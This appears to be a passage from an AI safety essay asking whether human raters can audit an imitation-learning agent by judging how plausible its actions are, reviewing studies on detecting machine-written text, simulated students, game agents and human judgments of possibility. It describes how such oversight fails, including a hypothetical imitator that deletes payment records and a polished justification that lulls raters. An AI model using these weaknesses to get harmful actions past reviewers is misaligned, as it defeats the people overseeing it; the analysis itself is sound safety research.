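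Genre probably accounts for some of these reversals. Wang's annotators scored 50.7 percent on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 80.3 percent on Vietnamese news. The researchers attribute the low Wikipedia score to language models having seen so much of Wikipedia that they reproduce its style closely. Kalashnikova and colleagues found structured, factual formats easier to identify than more complex genres, which would seem to make encyclopedia articles easy. Neither result gives a general rule about which genres are hard. Difficulty may depend on how much of a genre the model has learned.

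Readers also have to suspect that a machine might be present. Ramos describes a 2026 experiment by Kober and colleagues in which 21 women had text conversations. Those told beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who weren't told. The sample is tiny, but a gap of this size would help explain why people overlook machine writing in everyday life that they could recognize if they tried. Raters in a plausibility audit would always have the warning, but it may not help them much, since Jakesch's participants also knew that some of the profiles were machine-made.

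### What readers look for

Russell and colleagues sorted their readers' written explanations by the kind of clue mentioned. Vocabulary was mentioned in 53.1 percent of the explanations and sentence structure in 35.9 percent. The experts knew words that the models overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", and had noticed that the models often listed exactly three things. They also observed that human journalists repeat "says" where models use variants such as "notes" or "explains". They recognized some articles by their quotations, because every person quoted spoke in the same formal voice. Only one reader noticed the recurring names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of Claude's.

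Novices looked at some of the same features and drew the wrong conclusions. Russell's novices took any unusual or elegant word as a sign of a machine, and believed that humans make fewer grammatical errors than machines, when they make more. Jakesch's participants made the same mistake about grammar. They also associated long words and rare word combinations with machines, although both were more common in the human profiles. They took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, but the machine-written profiles mentioned family about as often. The Czech participants found the machine's passage easier to read about 70 percent of the time, but tended to assume the more readable passage was human-written.

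Such mistakes would do less harm if novices knew when they were guessing. Russell's novices rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.39. In the Czech study, participants without feedback were least reliable when they were most confident, and were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. Participants with feedback were usually right when they were highly confident. Russell's experts also became less confident as the task got harder, and 15.1 percent of their ratings were at the lowest level for the articles written to avoid their clues. An auditor could therefore use a trained rater's confidence, but not an untrained rater's, to decide which items need a second look.

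Jakesch and colleagues found that readers' reports of flaws in a text can distinguish machine-written from human-written profiles more accurately than readers' direct judgments of the source. They had 1,300 other people mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, with two or three people marking each profile, and didn't ask who had written them. These readers called 13.6 percent of the machine's profiles nonsensical, compared with 9.6 percent of the human ones, and 12.7 percent repetitive, compared with 7.1 percent. A simple rule that classified a profile as machine-made if at least one in three of its readers had called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 percent of the time. Participants who were asked directly about the source were right 51.7 percent of the time.

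Some of this gain may come from combining several people's answers. Even so, the readers could evidently see a difference when they focused on the text, but missed it when they relied on their theories about machines. The plausibility question might benefit in the same way, because it is about the item and not its producer. The effect is small, however. If the machine and people supplied equal numbers of profiles, one that a reader called nonsensical was only about 1.4 times as likely to come from the machine as from a person.

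A machine can also exploit mistaken beliefs that many judges share. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles participants would take for human. They then had their models write a large number of new profiles, and kept the fifth that the programs rated most likely to be taken for human. This is quantilization with q at 0.2 and the judges' expected approval as the score. Although the programs' predictions were right only about 58 percent of the time, new participants took 65.7 percent of the selected profiles for human, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles that people had written.

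Model-written text can pass as human more often than human-written text even without any selection. In Wang's test with tweets in Levantine Arabic, the annotator accepted 85.3 percent of GPT-4o's tweets as human, compared with 69.3 percent of the human tweets.

### Habits of style and knowledge of people

The experts' clues describe particular models, so they can stop working when the model changes. Reader 3 in Russell's study treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This worked until o1-pro began to use them, and the reader's hit rate fell from 93.3 percent to 16.7 percent and then to zero. Reader 2 relied heavily on a list of typical machine words and did worst on Claude, whose typical words were different. The majority vote stayed accurate in both cases, but it would not have with two or three more readers like these.

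A more basic difficulty is that readers can recognize a machine by its style, whatever action it proposes. Suppose the clerk imitator writes out each proposed action in its own words, and an expert reviews 10,000 proposals, one of which is to delete the payment records. If the expert does as well as Russell's readers did with GPT-4o, they will flag about 9,270 as machine-written. Nearly all of these will be ordinary refunds and requests for receipts. The deletion will probably be flagged as well, but the flag won't distinguish it from the rest.

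The auditor could remove the style by reducing every proposal to a plain entry such as "refund $40". That would take away the word choices, sentence patterns and names like Emily, which are most of the cues the experts know, so raters would have to rely on their knowledge of clerks. An editor who has spent two years correcting machine prose would have no advantage at this, and may know less about clerks than a clerk who has never used a language model. Experiments that use actions instead of text are closer to this situation because they give judges much less style to read.

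Training raters to judge plausibility would also be harder. Feedback helped the Czech participants because the researchers knew which passage was human. To give similar feedback on plausibility, an auditor would need to know how often people take each action. Company records can provide this for common actions, but not for an action that clerks take once in 100 million tickets, because very few companies have records of that many tickets.

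A few of the clues in these experiments concern what a text says. Players of *Real or Fake Text?* found machine-written recipes easier to detect than stories or news. The researchers suggest that this was because each recipe began with a list of ingredients, so a player could notice when a later step called for cream that wasn't listed. A rater could check an action against its situation in the same way, and might catch a clerk who refunds a payment that nobody made. Deleting the payment records would pass this check, because the records exist, the clerk has access to them, and the deletion does close the ticket. To see what is wrong with the deletion, a rater has to know that clerks don't do such things, and none of these experiments tested readers for that kind of knowledge.

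## Experiments on telling imitated actions from human actions

In most tests on actions, researchers record a person and a machine doing the same task, and judges watch a replay or read the steps, usually without an explanation. When a student deletes a line of code, for example, the judge has to guess whether it was a correction, an experiment or a slip. Raters who saw only plain entries such as "refund $40" would also have to guess the reason for each action.

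Judges can recognize a machine from details in a recording that are unrelated to which action it chose. For example, people type a few words at a time, while a program may insert a whole page at once. Researchers have to decide which of these differences to remove before judges see the recordings, and that decision can change the experiment's result.

### Student programmers

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that simulates beginners learning to code. Language models are usually bad at this because they solve the problem too quickly. On one task, a model given a simple instruction succeeded every time, in about six steps. BEAGLE adds a controller that decides when the simulated student plans, writes or debugs, using probabilities estimated from nine real students' sessions. It also withholds some knowledge from the language model that writes the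 code. On the same task, BEAGLE usually used nearly all of its 30 steps and succeeded in only 10 percent of runs.

The researchers showed 71 people 12 traces each, half real and half simulated by BEAGLE. A trace was an animated sequence of about 25 or more snapshots of a program being written. Judges could pause and replay it, but they saw no time stamps and none of the student's thoughts. BEAGLE tends to write complete functions, so the researchers used another program to break its changes into small increments that looked like typing. They argue that this added no reasoning or errors, but the judges were still evaluating BEAGLE together with a hand-designed imitation of typing.

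Of the 852 classifications, 52.8 percent were correct. Judges recognized 62.2 percent of the real traces but only 43.4 percent of the simulated ones. They called the other 56.6 percent of simulated traces real, so they favored that answer for both kinds of trace and gave it slightly more often when it was right. BEAGLE therefore did not seem more human than the students, even though judges identified fewer than half of its traces. As detectors of machine behavior, the judges had a hit rate of 43.4 percent and a false-alarm rate of 37.8 percent.

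Wang and colleagues separate ability from bias with signal detection theory. In this theory, each trace gives the judge an impression of realness, and the judge answers "real" when it exceeds a cutoff. Impressions of real and simulated traces form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centers in standard deviations, d′, measures ability. The criterion c, which is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the centers, measures bias. Here d′ was 0.15, so the curves almost coincided, and c was −0.24, so the cutoff was low enough that judges called more than half of each kind of trace real.

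A result close to chance does not prove that judges have no ability, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test. They treated any d′ between −0.3 and 0.3 as equivalent to zero, and the test ruled out values outside that margin (p = 0.038). But an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.3 would be right 56 percent of the time, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.12. The safety target calculated earlier for a quantilizer with q at 1 in 10 allowed a TV of only 0.0001. The margin is 1,200 times too wide for that purpose, though it may be narrow enough to judge whether simulated students look convincing.

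The equivalence result is also fragile. The standard error of 0.087 matches a calculation that treats all 852 answers as independent, but each judge gave 12 of them. If answers from the same judge tend to be right or wrong together, the true standard error is larger, and one just 10 percent larger would raise the p-value above 0.05. The reported figures give a 90 percent confidence interval for d′ of roughly 0 to 0.29, so the judges may have had some real ability.

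The simulated students' actions did differ from those of real students. The researchers measured how BEAGLE and real students divided their steps among writing, debugging and assessing code, and found a KL divergence of 0.31, where zero would mean identical proportions, though the real proportions come from only 23 sessions. Some judges noticed that the simulated students wrote long explanatory notes inside their code and loaded the mathematics library before they needed it, while real students copied lines and then changed the names. Judges who know how beginners work could use these clues. Others relied on comments in the code, which were similar in both kinds of trace, and one participant wondered whether bad code pointed to a bad programmer or an inconsistent machine.

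Graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the traces, not the judges' experience, limited accuracy. The comparison is weak because only about five of the judges (7 percent) were beginners. Educators, who might be expected to know best how students go wrong, made up 5 percent.

The researchers describe no attempt to include unusual actions. The real traces came from a pilot study with 13 sessions, and an action that students take once in 10,000 steps would probably not appear in any of them. The experiment therefore tested whether BEAGLE's typical behavior looked ordinary.

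### Navigation in a video game

Game developers have long wanted computer-controlled characters that behave like people, and contests such as the 2K BotPrize tested such characters in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament* in the 2000s. When judges also had to play, some focused on either the game or the judging and neglected the other. Later researchers often used recorded video instead.

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, showed 60 people pairs of videos in which a character ran to a target in a large three-dimensional game. In six of the ten pairs, a human player controlled one character and a program controlled the other, and judges chose the one they thought more likely to be human. The programs were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for doing well at a task, rather than by imitating people. One, the "symbolic" agent, received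 only numbers such as its position and the direction of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated these comparisons with paid online workers and added a third agent. They had seen the older agents swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move too slowly. The new "reward-shaping" agent lost points for each of these behaviors during training and could turn by smaller angles.

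| Study | Agent | Judges | How often judges picked the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | Hybrid | 30 | 84% (mean) |
| Devlin and colleagues | Symbolic | 30 | 77% (mean) |
| Milani and colleagues | Hybrid | 50 | 83% (median) |
| Milani and colleagues | Symbolic | 50 | 83% (median) |
| Milani and colleagues | Reward-shaping | 92 | 50% (median) |

An agent passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50 percent. Only the reward-shaping agent passed. This measure is coarse because each judge saw only six pairs, so the median moves in steps of about 8 or 17 percentage points. Judges who were right 57 percent of the time would still have a median score of three out of six.

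The older agents were easy to detect, especially for a group of judges. In 2021, a majority of judges picked the human in every human-agent pair. The judges were less consistent about which agent was more human-like. They usually chose the hybrid when comparing the two agents directly, but they also distinguished the hybrid from a human player slightly more often than they distinguished the symbolic agent from one. This difference was barely significant and may be due to chance or to the particular videos.

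The two studies also asked judges different questions. Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to be human, which is a question about the source of the behavior. Milani and colleagues asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world, which is closer to a question about plausibility, and their judges interpreted it in different ways. One objected that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping from such a height. Another thought a character looked human because it bumped into a wall, as players do when they look away for a moment. Of the 53 written explanations the researchers checked, 11 clearly concerned how people play video games, two clearly concerned how people move in real life, and 40 could have meant either.

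Judges most often mentioned smooth movement, responsiveness to the surroundings and a sense of purpose. The more accurate judges tended to associate smoothness with people, while the less accurate ones more often associated it with machines, perhaps because they expected a machine to move perfectly. Neither rule is reliable, because a designer can make an agent's movement more or less smooth. Familiarity with games made no measurable difference to accuracy. Milani and colleagues suggest this is because everybody knows how people walk and run, and they expect experience to matter more in the full game.

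Both studies drew their videos at random, and all the judges of a given agent saw the same six human-agent pairs. Having 92 judges for the reward-shaping agent gives a more reliable measure of what people think of those six videos, but no more information about what else the agent does. If it did something bizarre in one run out of 100, six randomly chosen runs would have only a 6 percent chance of including that behavior. The chance could be even lower because Milani and colleagues left out videos that were very short or too long, and an agent that gets stuck or wanders off produces long ones.

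### Judges who know the person

Most people have seen others walk, but few know how a particular person or profession behaves. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how much this knowledge matters. They built five simulations of a volunteer from about ten years of that person's private messages. Some used a language model trained further on the messages, others gave an unchanged model relevant old messages for each reply, and two combined both methods. The prompts were everyday remarks and questions about opinions, such as whether the person preferred big cities or small ones.

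Judges ranked the volunteer's real reply and the five simulated ones by how plausible each was as the volunteer's own. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Another five were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographic details.

The volunteer's friends put the real reply first more often than any of the simulated ones. The strangers' favorite was a simulation, which they ranked significantly above the real person. It used an unchanged model with access to old messages, and simulations of this type did worst among the friends.

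The p-values are low, about 1 in 20 million for the strangers' preference and 0.006 for the friends', but they come from counting many rankings by the same 12 judges. They are evidence that these judges had consistent preferences on these prompts, but they don't establish how other strangers or friends would respond. There was also only one volunteer, whose style may have been unusually easy or hard to recognize.

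The judges were evaluating chat messages, so the friends may have recognized the volunteer's brevity or favorite phrases as well as the opinions. In one example, the volunteer gave a short, definite answer in favor of big cities, while the strangers' favorite simulation weighed both sides. That simulation had the worst average rank of the five on that question. A friend could have rejected its answer as too long or too undecided, and only the second reason would reflect knowledge of what the volunteer thinks.

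Even so, the experiment points to a possible weakness in hiring outside raters. A stranger with a job description can check whether a reply would suit someone in that job, but that is a much easier test to pass than whether it suits the actual demonstrator. An auditor of the clerk imitator would do better to recruit experienced clerks from the same office. However, friends and colleagues have mostly seen ordinary behavior, and the prompts in this experiment were ordinary too. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a friend can distinguish something the volunteer would do once in ten years from something the volunteer would never do.

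### Believable actions and accurate ones

Researchers can compare a machine's choices with a record of what people did, without using judges. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, containing 230,965 actions by 3,526 people. They gave a language model the pages a shopper had seen and the shopper's actions so far, and asked for the next action. The model could click on something, type a search or end the session. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the words of a search.

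The best model without special training, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86 percent of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 17.26 percent after training on other shoppers' sessions and on explanations that another language model had invented for each action. On a second collection of sessions, from 51 shoppers, the best model without special training scored 21.28 percent and the trained one 35.14 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

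Such figures do not directly measure how good an imitation is, because people in the same situation do different things and even a perfect imitator will often disagree with the record. Suppose clerks give refunds 60 percent of the time, request receipts 30 percent and make referrals 10 percent, and an imitator chooses each action with the same probability. Its choice will match the clerk's only 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Shoppers can click on thousands of products and type countless searches, so the best achievable score may be quite low. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching is strict and suggest comparing overall frequencies as well. The models also worked from simplified page code, while shoppers could see pictures.

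The models got the overall frequency of some actions wrong. Human shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, more than seven times as often as they applied filters. Untrained models applied filters and bought things too often, and rarely revised a search. In one example, a shopper searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The trained model made the same second search, while a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, clicked on a gift card.

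A rater who saw only a click on the gift card, a purchase or the use of a filter would have no reason to find it implausible. The models took these actions too often, which a judge could notice only by seeing many sessions and knowing how often real shoppers buy. The study shows that an imitator can take plausible actions too often, but it does not show that people would have believed the sessions, because Lu and colleagues did not ask raters to judge them.

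The same researchers had the models predict whether a session would end in a purchase and scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.01 percent and the trained Qwen model 33.86 percent. About 14 percent of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the same was true of the test sessions, a program that always predicted a purchase would have scored about 24 percent, higher than every untrained model's score.

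A rare action barely affects average accuracy, but a large record can still reveal it. The clerk imitator deletes payment records once in 10,000 tickets, so it would delete records about 23 times if it handled 230,965 tickets, while a record of that many human decisions would almost certainly contain no deletions. An auditor could find the discrepancy by counting deletions, without asking anyone whether deletion seemed plausible, but this works only if somebody counts that type of action. Lu and colleagues excluded what they call illegal actions, presumably ones that the page did not allow, from their analysis of the models' errors. That is sensible for a shopping study, but a safety auditor would want to look at those actions first.

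### Believability as a test of simulations

Many researchers now use language models to simulate whole communities, for example to study how opinions spread, and they often judge the simulations by whether they look believable. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 such papers. Fifteen used subjective judgment as their only form of validation, and 22 used it as their only primary form. In the worst cases, a language model rated its own believability. Some researchers defend this by arguing that models judge as well as people do, but the review treats that as a reason to distrust human judgment too.

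The review's main objection is that believable text may be irrelevant to a simulation's purpose. If researchers want to know how a change to a social network would affect its users, the simulation has to accurately reproduce when users respond to one another and what they do next. Realistic slang in the messages does not help with this. The same objection applies to a plausibility audit in which raters are impressed by how naturally a proposal is written.

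Researchers can add stronger checks. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of personality and polarization in simulated groups, accepts the criticism and repeats its experiments with a second family of language models. It also includes a neutral discussion topic to detect effects that come only from the models' style of response. These checks can show that a result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but not that people behave the same way, since both families may make the same mistake.

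An older remedy is to ask experts whether simulated people are believable, consistent and sociologically plausible. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) report in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that this remains common. A structured procedure may make the experts agree more often, but they can still agree on a wrong answer, as readers did in the text experiments.

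Experts who examine only the overall outcome can also struggle to judge an imitation, because quite different rules of behavior can produce the same totals. Modelers who write explicit rules have dealt with this by requiring a simulation to reproduce several observed patterns at once, such as patterns in individual behavior and in the whole population. Taillandier and colleagues point out that the rules inside a language model are hidden, so a researcher cannot inspect them and discard the wrong ones. An imitator might match all the clerks' totals in ordinary situations and still respond differently from them in an unfamiliar one.

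Taillandier and colleagues also describe what they call the Fluency Fallacy, in which people fail to notice that a simulated decision is wrong because it comes with a well-written justification. They base this on earlier psychological research and did not test it themselves. If they are right, an auditor should be careful about showing raters the imitator's reasons. For example, if a proposal to delete payment records came with a paragraph about removing duplicates and protecting the customer's privacy, a rater might accept the deletion because the paragraph sounds like something a careful clerk would write.

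Removing the justification, as BEAGLE did with its simulated students' thoughts, prevents this but also removes useful information. Real clerks sometimes delete duplicate records, and a rater who sees only "delete record 4471" cannot tell whether the record is a duplicate or the only evidence of the payment. The auditor could supply that fact from the database, so that the rater does not have to rely on the imitator's account.

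## Experiments on how people judge what others would do

A rater who has all the facts of a case still has to decide what "plausible" means. The rater might judge whether the action is possible, whether it is wrong, how likely it is, or how many people would take it. Psychologists have studied each of these judgments, though not in audits of imitators, and their results suggest which mistakes raters will tend to make.

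### Four meanings of "plausible"

Suppose the clerk imitator proposes to delete a customer's payment records, and a rater has to say whether a clerk would plausibly do this. The rater could be answering any of four questions.

| What the rater asks | Likely answer about the deletion | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent: do clerks do this? | No | False alarms on genuine actions that are merely uncommon |
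| Possible: could a clerk do this? | Yes, since clerks have access to the records | Misses of anything a clerk is able to do |
| Understandable: can I see why a clerk would? | Yes, to hide a mistake or to get revenge | Misses of anything with an imaginable motive, and false alarms on real actions whose motive is hidden |
| Acceptable: would a decent clerk do this? | No | False alarms on real misconduct, and misses of harmless-looking actions that clerks never take |

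Only the question about frequency addresses what the auditor wants to know. The answer has to be a number, because a yes or no would not distinguish the clerks' occasional odd voucher from the deletion.

Raters may not keep these questions apart. In *The psychological representation of modality*, Phillips and Knobe (2018) point out that English speakers use "can't" for things that are physically impossible, morally wrong or very unlikely. They follow a standard linguistic theory that gives the word a single meaning. "John can do that" is true if John does it in at least one of the possibilities under consideration, and the context determines which possibilities those are. People often leave out physically impossible, immoral and improbable possibilities all together. If "plausibly" works in a similar way, a rater may reject an action without knowing whether they ruled it out as impossible,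 immoral or improbable.

A rater who rejects wrong actions may simply be judging how probable they are, since people do wrong things less often than innocent ones. Phillips and Knobe answer this objection with studies of how people pick out the cause of an event. People chose an immoral action as the cause even when it had been extremely likely, so its wrongness must have had an effect of its own. But naming a cause is a different task from judging plausibility, so the objection still has some force for an audit.

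### Wrong actions that seem impossible

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, ran three studies on how people judge possibility when they have no time to think. In one scenario, Josh is on his way to catch a flight when his car breaks down. Participants judged whether it was possible for him to hail a taxi (an ordinary action), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport to the airport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transport (immoral) or sell his car for a ride (irrational). The full set had 144 such events. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half could reflect first.

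Published accounts agree that participants called immoral actions impossible more often under time pressure, but they give different figures. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that participants called a quarter of immoral actions impossible after reflection and as many as half when they had to hurry. In a summary for a general audience, TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips reports that people gave this answer for almost 40 percent of immoral and irrational actions when hurried, and rarely after reflection. Combining the two kinds of action may explain part of the difference, since Phillips (2017) reports in a blog post that the effect was weaker for irrational ones. Participants judged ordinary actions possible at either speed.

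The second study asked other questions, such as what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. When participants had to hurry, their answers to all of them moved closer to their judgments of what the person ought to do. The third study looked at judgments that depend on what seemed possible, such as whether somebody was forced to act. These matched the hurried judgments of possibility better than the reflective ones. A rater's opinion of what a clerk would do might rest on the same quick impression, even without time pressure.

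A later paper, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, tested 240 actions in 12 situations and considered whether hurried people just answer at random or say no to everything. Hurried participants again called immoral and irrational actions impossible more often, but they also called physically impossible actions possible more often, so they weren't just saying no. This pattern alone doesn't easily rule out random answers, which would also pull both kinds of judgment towards the middle. But random answers should have made participants' responses to different questions less alike, and under time pressure the responses became more alike. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the original effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect the data.

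The first consequence for an audit is that raters may flag a harmful action because it is wrong, however common it is. This helps if the company only wants to block harmful proposals such as the deletion, even if the rater's reason has little to do with clerks' habits. But the check would be unreliable even for that purpose, since hurried participants still called at least half of the immoral actions possible. It would also miss harmful actions that don't look wrong.

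The second consequence is that raters can mistake accurate imitation of real misconduct for an error. Suppose that a clerk pockets a customer's refund once in 5,000 tickets, and that an accurate imitator proposes to do so equally often. Raters who reject this as something a clerk would never do are reporting an imitation error that doesn't exist. Blocking the theft does the company no harm, but if the raters' flags are used to measure accuracy, an imitator that never stole would score higher than one that matched the clerks exactly. A company might well prefer the imitator that never stole, but it should not take the higher score as evidence that the model was accurate about everything else.

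Giving raters more time reduces these false alarms but risks misses. After reflection, most people accept that a person could do something wrong. Raters who take "plausible" to mean "possible" will then judge the deletion plausible, because a clerk could delete the records. More time therefore helps only if raters are asked how often clerks do this.

In the later study, 584 people also answered moral questions about the same 240 actions. Under time pressure, they were more likely to say that improbable and irrational actions were not morally permissible, although there is nothing wrong with, for example, discovering a nut-free cake in the house. So a hurried rater may also mistake an unusual action for a wrong one. Time pressure also made the exact wording of the question matter less. The study used five phrasings, including whether an action was "okay", whether it was "morally acceptable"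 and whether the person "should" do it. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to two different phrasings was 0.83 when people hurried and only 0.23 when they reflected. An auditor who words the plausibility question carefully may lose the benefit if raters work quickly.

In the same study, 240 people rated how improbable the actions were. They rated the immoral actions nearly as improbable as the ones the researchers had designed to be improbable, and the difference could be due to chance. Raters may therefore think wrong actions are rare, and asking them about frequency may not remove the influence of morality. It is unknown whether the ratings were mistaken, because nobody counted how often people do these things.

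Phillips and Cushman suggest that people have a second way of thinking about possibility, which allows for bad behavior in others. According to Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips thinks that people use the morally limited way for their own actions and those of people close to them, and the second way to anticipate harm. Friends of the volunteer in the chat-message experiment recognized the real replies better than strangers did, which is a reason to hire raters from the clerks' own office. But if Phillips's speculation is right, those colleagues may also be the least willing to believe that a clerk would steal.

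### What ratings near zero can distinguish

An auditor could avoid some of these problems by asking for a likelihood instead of a verdict. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested how finely people rate events at the bottom of that scale. They wrote 70 descriptions of everyday activities, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. For example, the description of chilling a drink ended with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". An impossible event breaks the laws of nature, while an inconceivable one makes no literal sense.

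Fifty participants each rated all 70 activities, with one of the four endings for each. They moved an unnumbered slider between "extremely unlikely" and "extremely likely" to show how likely someone would be to do this, and the researchers recorded its position as a score from 0 to 100.

| Kind of event | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Washing your hair with shampoo | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Washing your hair with detergent | 45.6 |
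| Impossible | Washing your hair with a rainbow | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Washing your hair with applause | 4.2 |

After adjusting for differences between activities, Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between the likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events, the two lowest classes, in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.37 and 0.79). Yet people can tell these classes apart. In another experiment, 149 participants sorted the same events into four categories, and they put 83 percent of the inconceivable events under "nonsense" and 63 percent of the impossible ones under "impossible".

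This result is less damaging to an audit than it may seem. Impossible and inconceivable events never happen, so a rater who gives them the same likelihood is not mistaken. The auditor needs to tell apart rare actions that do happen, such as the voucher and the deletion, and Hu and colleagues did not test anything like that.

Their figures show that one can't read such a slider as a probability. A rainbow, if it was typical of its class, got a mean rating of about 5, but people don't use rainbows in 5 percent of hair washes. Detergent would be near the middle of the scale, although surely far fewer than 45 percent of hair washes involve it. Participants may have been judging whether anybody ever does this, since the question asked about "someone" and did not say how many people or occasions to consider. On a true probability scale from 0 to 100, the imitator's deletion rate of 1 in 10,000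 would be 0.01 and the clerks' rate would be 0.000001. Nobody could set a slider that precisely, and both values are far below the score that participants gave to impossible things.

Comparisons might work better. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people agreed that some impossible feats are more impossible than others (levitating a rock seems harder than levitating a feather). They suggest that people might also rank inconceivable events consistently if asked. An auditor could have raters rank proposed actions from most to least common among clerks. A ranking might place the voucher above the deletion, which is more than a yes-or-no answer provides. It would not show how many times as common the voucher is, which the auditor also needs to know.

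Hu and colleagues measured the probability that five neural language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, assigned to each ending. On average, the models ranked the four classes in the expected order and separated the two lowest, but their probabilities varied a good deal among impossible events that people had rated close to zero. The probability of a sentence is a poor measure of how often the event happens because, as the researchers point out, people write about surprising events more than about routine ones, and they write fiction. This is a problem for an auditor who uses a second model to judge rare actions. That model could also share the imitator's mistakes if it was trained on similar text.

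### Forecasts of other people's behavior

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the best-known case of people badly misjudging what others would do. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he told volunteers to give a man in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake. Milgram described the situation to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. The students' predictions of how many would continue to the last switch, at 450 volts, ranged from 0 to 3 percent and averaged 1.2 percent. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers (65 percent) continued to that switch.

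Experts did no better. Milgram reported in 1965 that forty psychiatrists expected little more than one person in a thousand to reach the last switch. But 25 of 40 participants reached it in the version he had described to the psychiatrists, in which participants could hear the man protesting.

An accurate imitator of Milgram's volunteers would have continued to 450 volts 65 percent of the time. That is 54 times the rate the Yale students forecast, so if they had audited the imitator, they would have reported a serious error. Phillips and Cushman's results would predict this false alarm, since the action was cruel. The students also had only a description, while the volunteers had an experimenter beside them who kept telling them to continue. Similarly, a rater who reads a ticket doesn't feel the pressure of a queue of angry customers or a manager who counts closed tickets.

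Milgram's experiments are famous partly because the result was so surprising, which makes them a poor guide to how well people usually predict what others will do. In *Perception of Social Distributions* (1985), Nisbett and Kunda asked college students to estimate how a range of attitudes and everyday behaviors were distributed among their fellow students, and compared the estimates with what students reported about themselves. The estimates were fairly accurate about the average and the general shape of the distributions. The main error was a false consensus effect, in which students overestimated how similar others were to themselves.

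People therefore seem able to estimate what is common among those they live with, and an audit could use this ability for the everyday part of a clerk's work. Experienced clerks could probably say whether refunds make up closer to 60 or 30 percent of responses. This doesn't show that people can judge rare actions, since a survey of a few hundred students would probably contain none.

The false consensus effect can cause either kind of error. A rater who has never been tempted to cheat will tend to think that clerks cheat less than they do, and will flag an accurate imitator. A rater who often cuts corners may think that everybody does, and pass an imitator that cuts them too often. These errors would partly cancel when averaged across a panel that resembled the clerks. But companies usually choose careful and honest people to check others' work, and a panel of them would lean towards false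 alarms about carelessness and dishonesty.

People's ideas about behavior also lean towards what they consider good. *What Comes to Mind?* reports two experiments on the quantities people think of first. In the first, participants named quantities such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day, and their answers fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. In the second, participants were shown how long people spent on an invented hobby called "flubbing" and how good it was to spend that long. How readily an amount then came to mind roughly followed the product of how common it was and how good it was, so an amount had to be both to come to mind readily.

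A rater who judges plausibility by how easily an action comes to mind would underestimate how often people do things the rater considers bad. Suppose clerks give a refund 50 percent of the time, ask for a receipt 40 percent of the time and brush the customer off 10 percent of the time. If the rater considers the first two equally good and the brush-off a tenth as good, multiplying each action's frequency by its relative value gives 50, 40 and 1. The brush-off would then make up about 1 percent of what comes to mind, although it is 10 percent of what clerks do. The rater might well flag an imitator that brushed off one customer in ten, as the clerks do.

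The same tendency could also make raters miss implausible actions. An imitator might approve large refunds on the customer's word alone far more often than clerks do, but each refund would look to a rater like the decision of a kind clerk. A quantilizer whose score rewards closed tickets could make such refunds routine, because a refunded customer rarely complains again. The experiments tested judgments about amounts of an activity, and nobody has shown that choices between different actions follow the same product rule. If they do, raters will be least likely to notice an imitator that is too obliging.

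### Unusual actions that people do take

An accurate imitator sometimes does odd things because people do, and raters then have to accept actions they would not have expected. The improbable events in *Shades of Zero* test this, since all of them are unconventional but physically possible. When the 149 participants sorted these events into categories, 55 percent of their answers were "improbable" and 36 percent were "probable", but 7 percent wrongly called an event "impossible".

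Participants more often made the opposite mistake, calling 12 percent of the impossible events improbable. If an auditor had counted "impossible" and "nonsense" as flags, the participants would have flagged about 87 percent of the impossible events and 9 percent of the improbable ones. That is a useful difference, but the events were short descriptions of physical acts, and most people know how fire and ice behave. That knowledge would not help them judge an action such as deleting a payment record, which breaks no law of nature.

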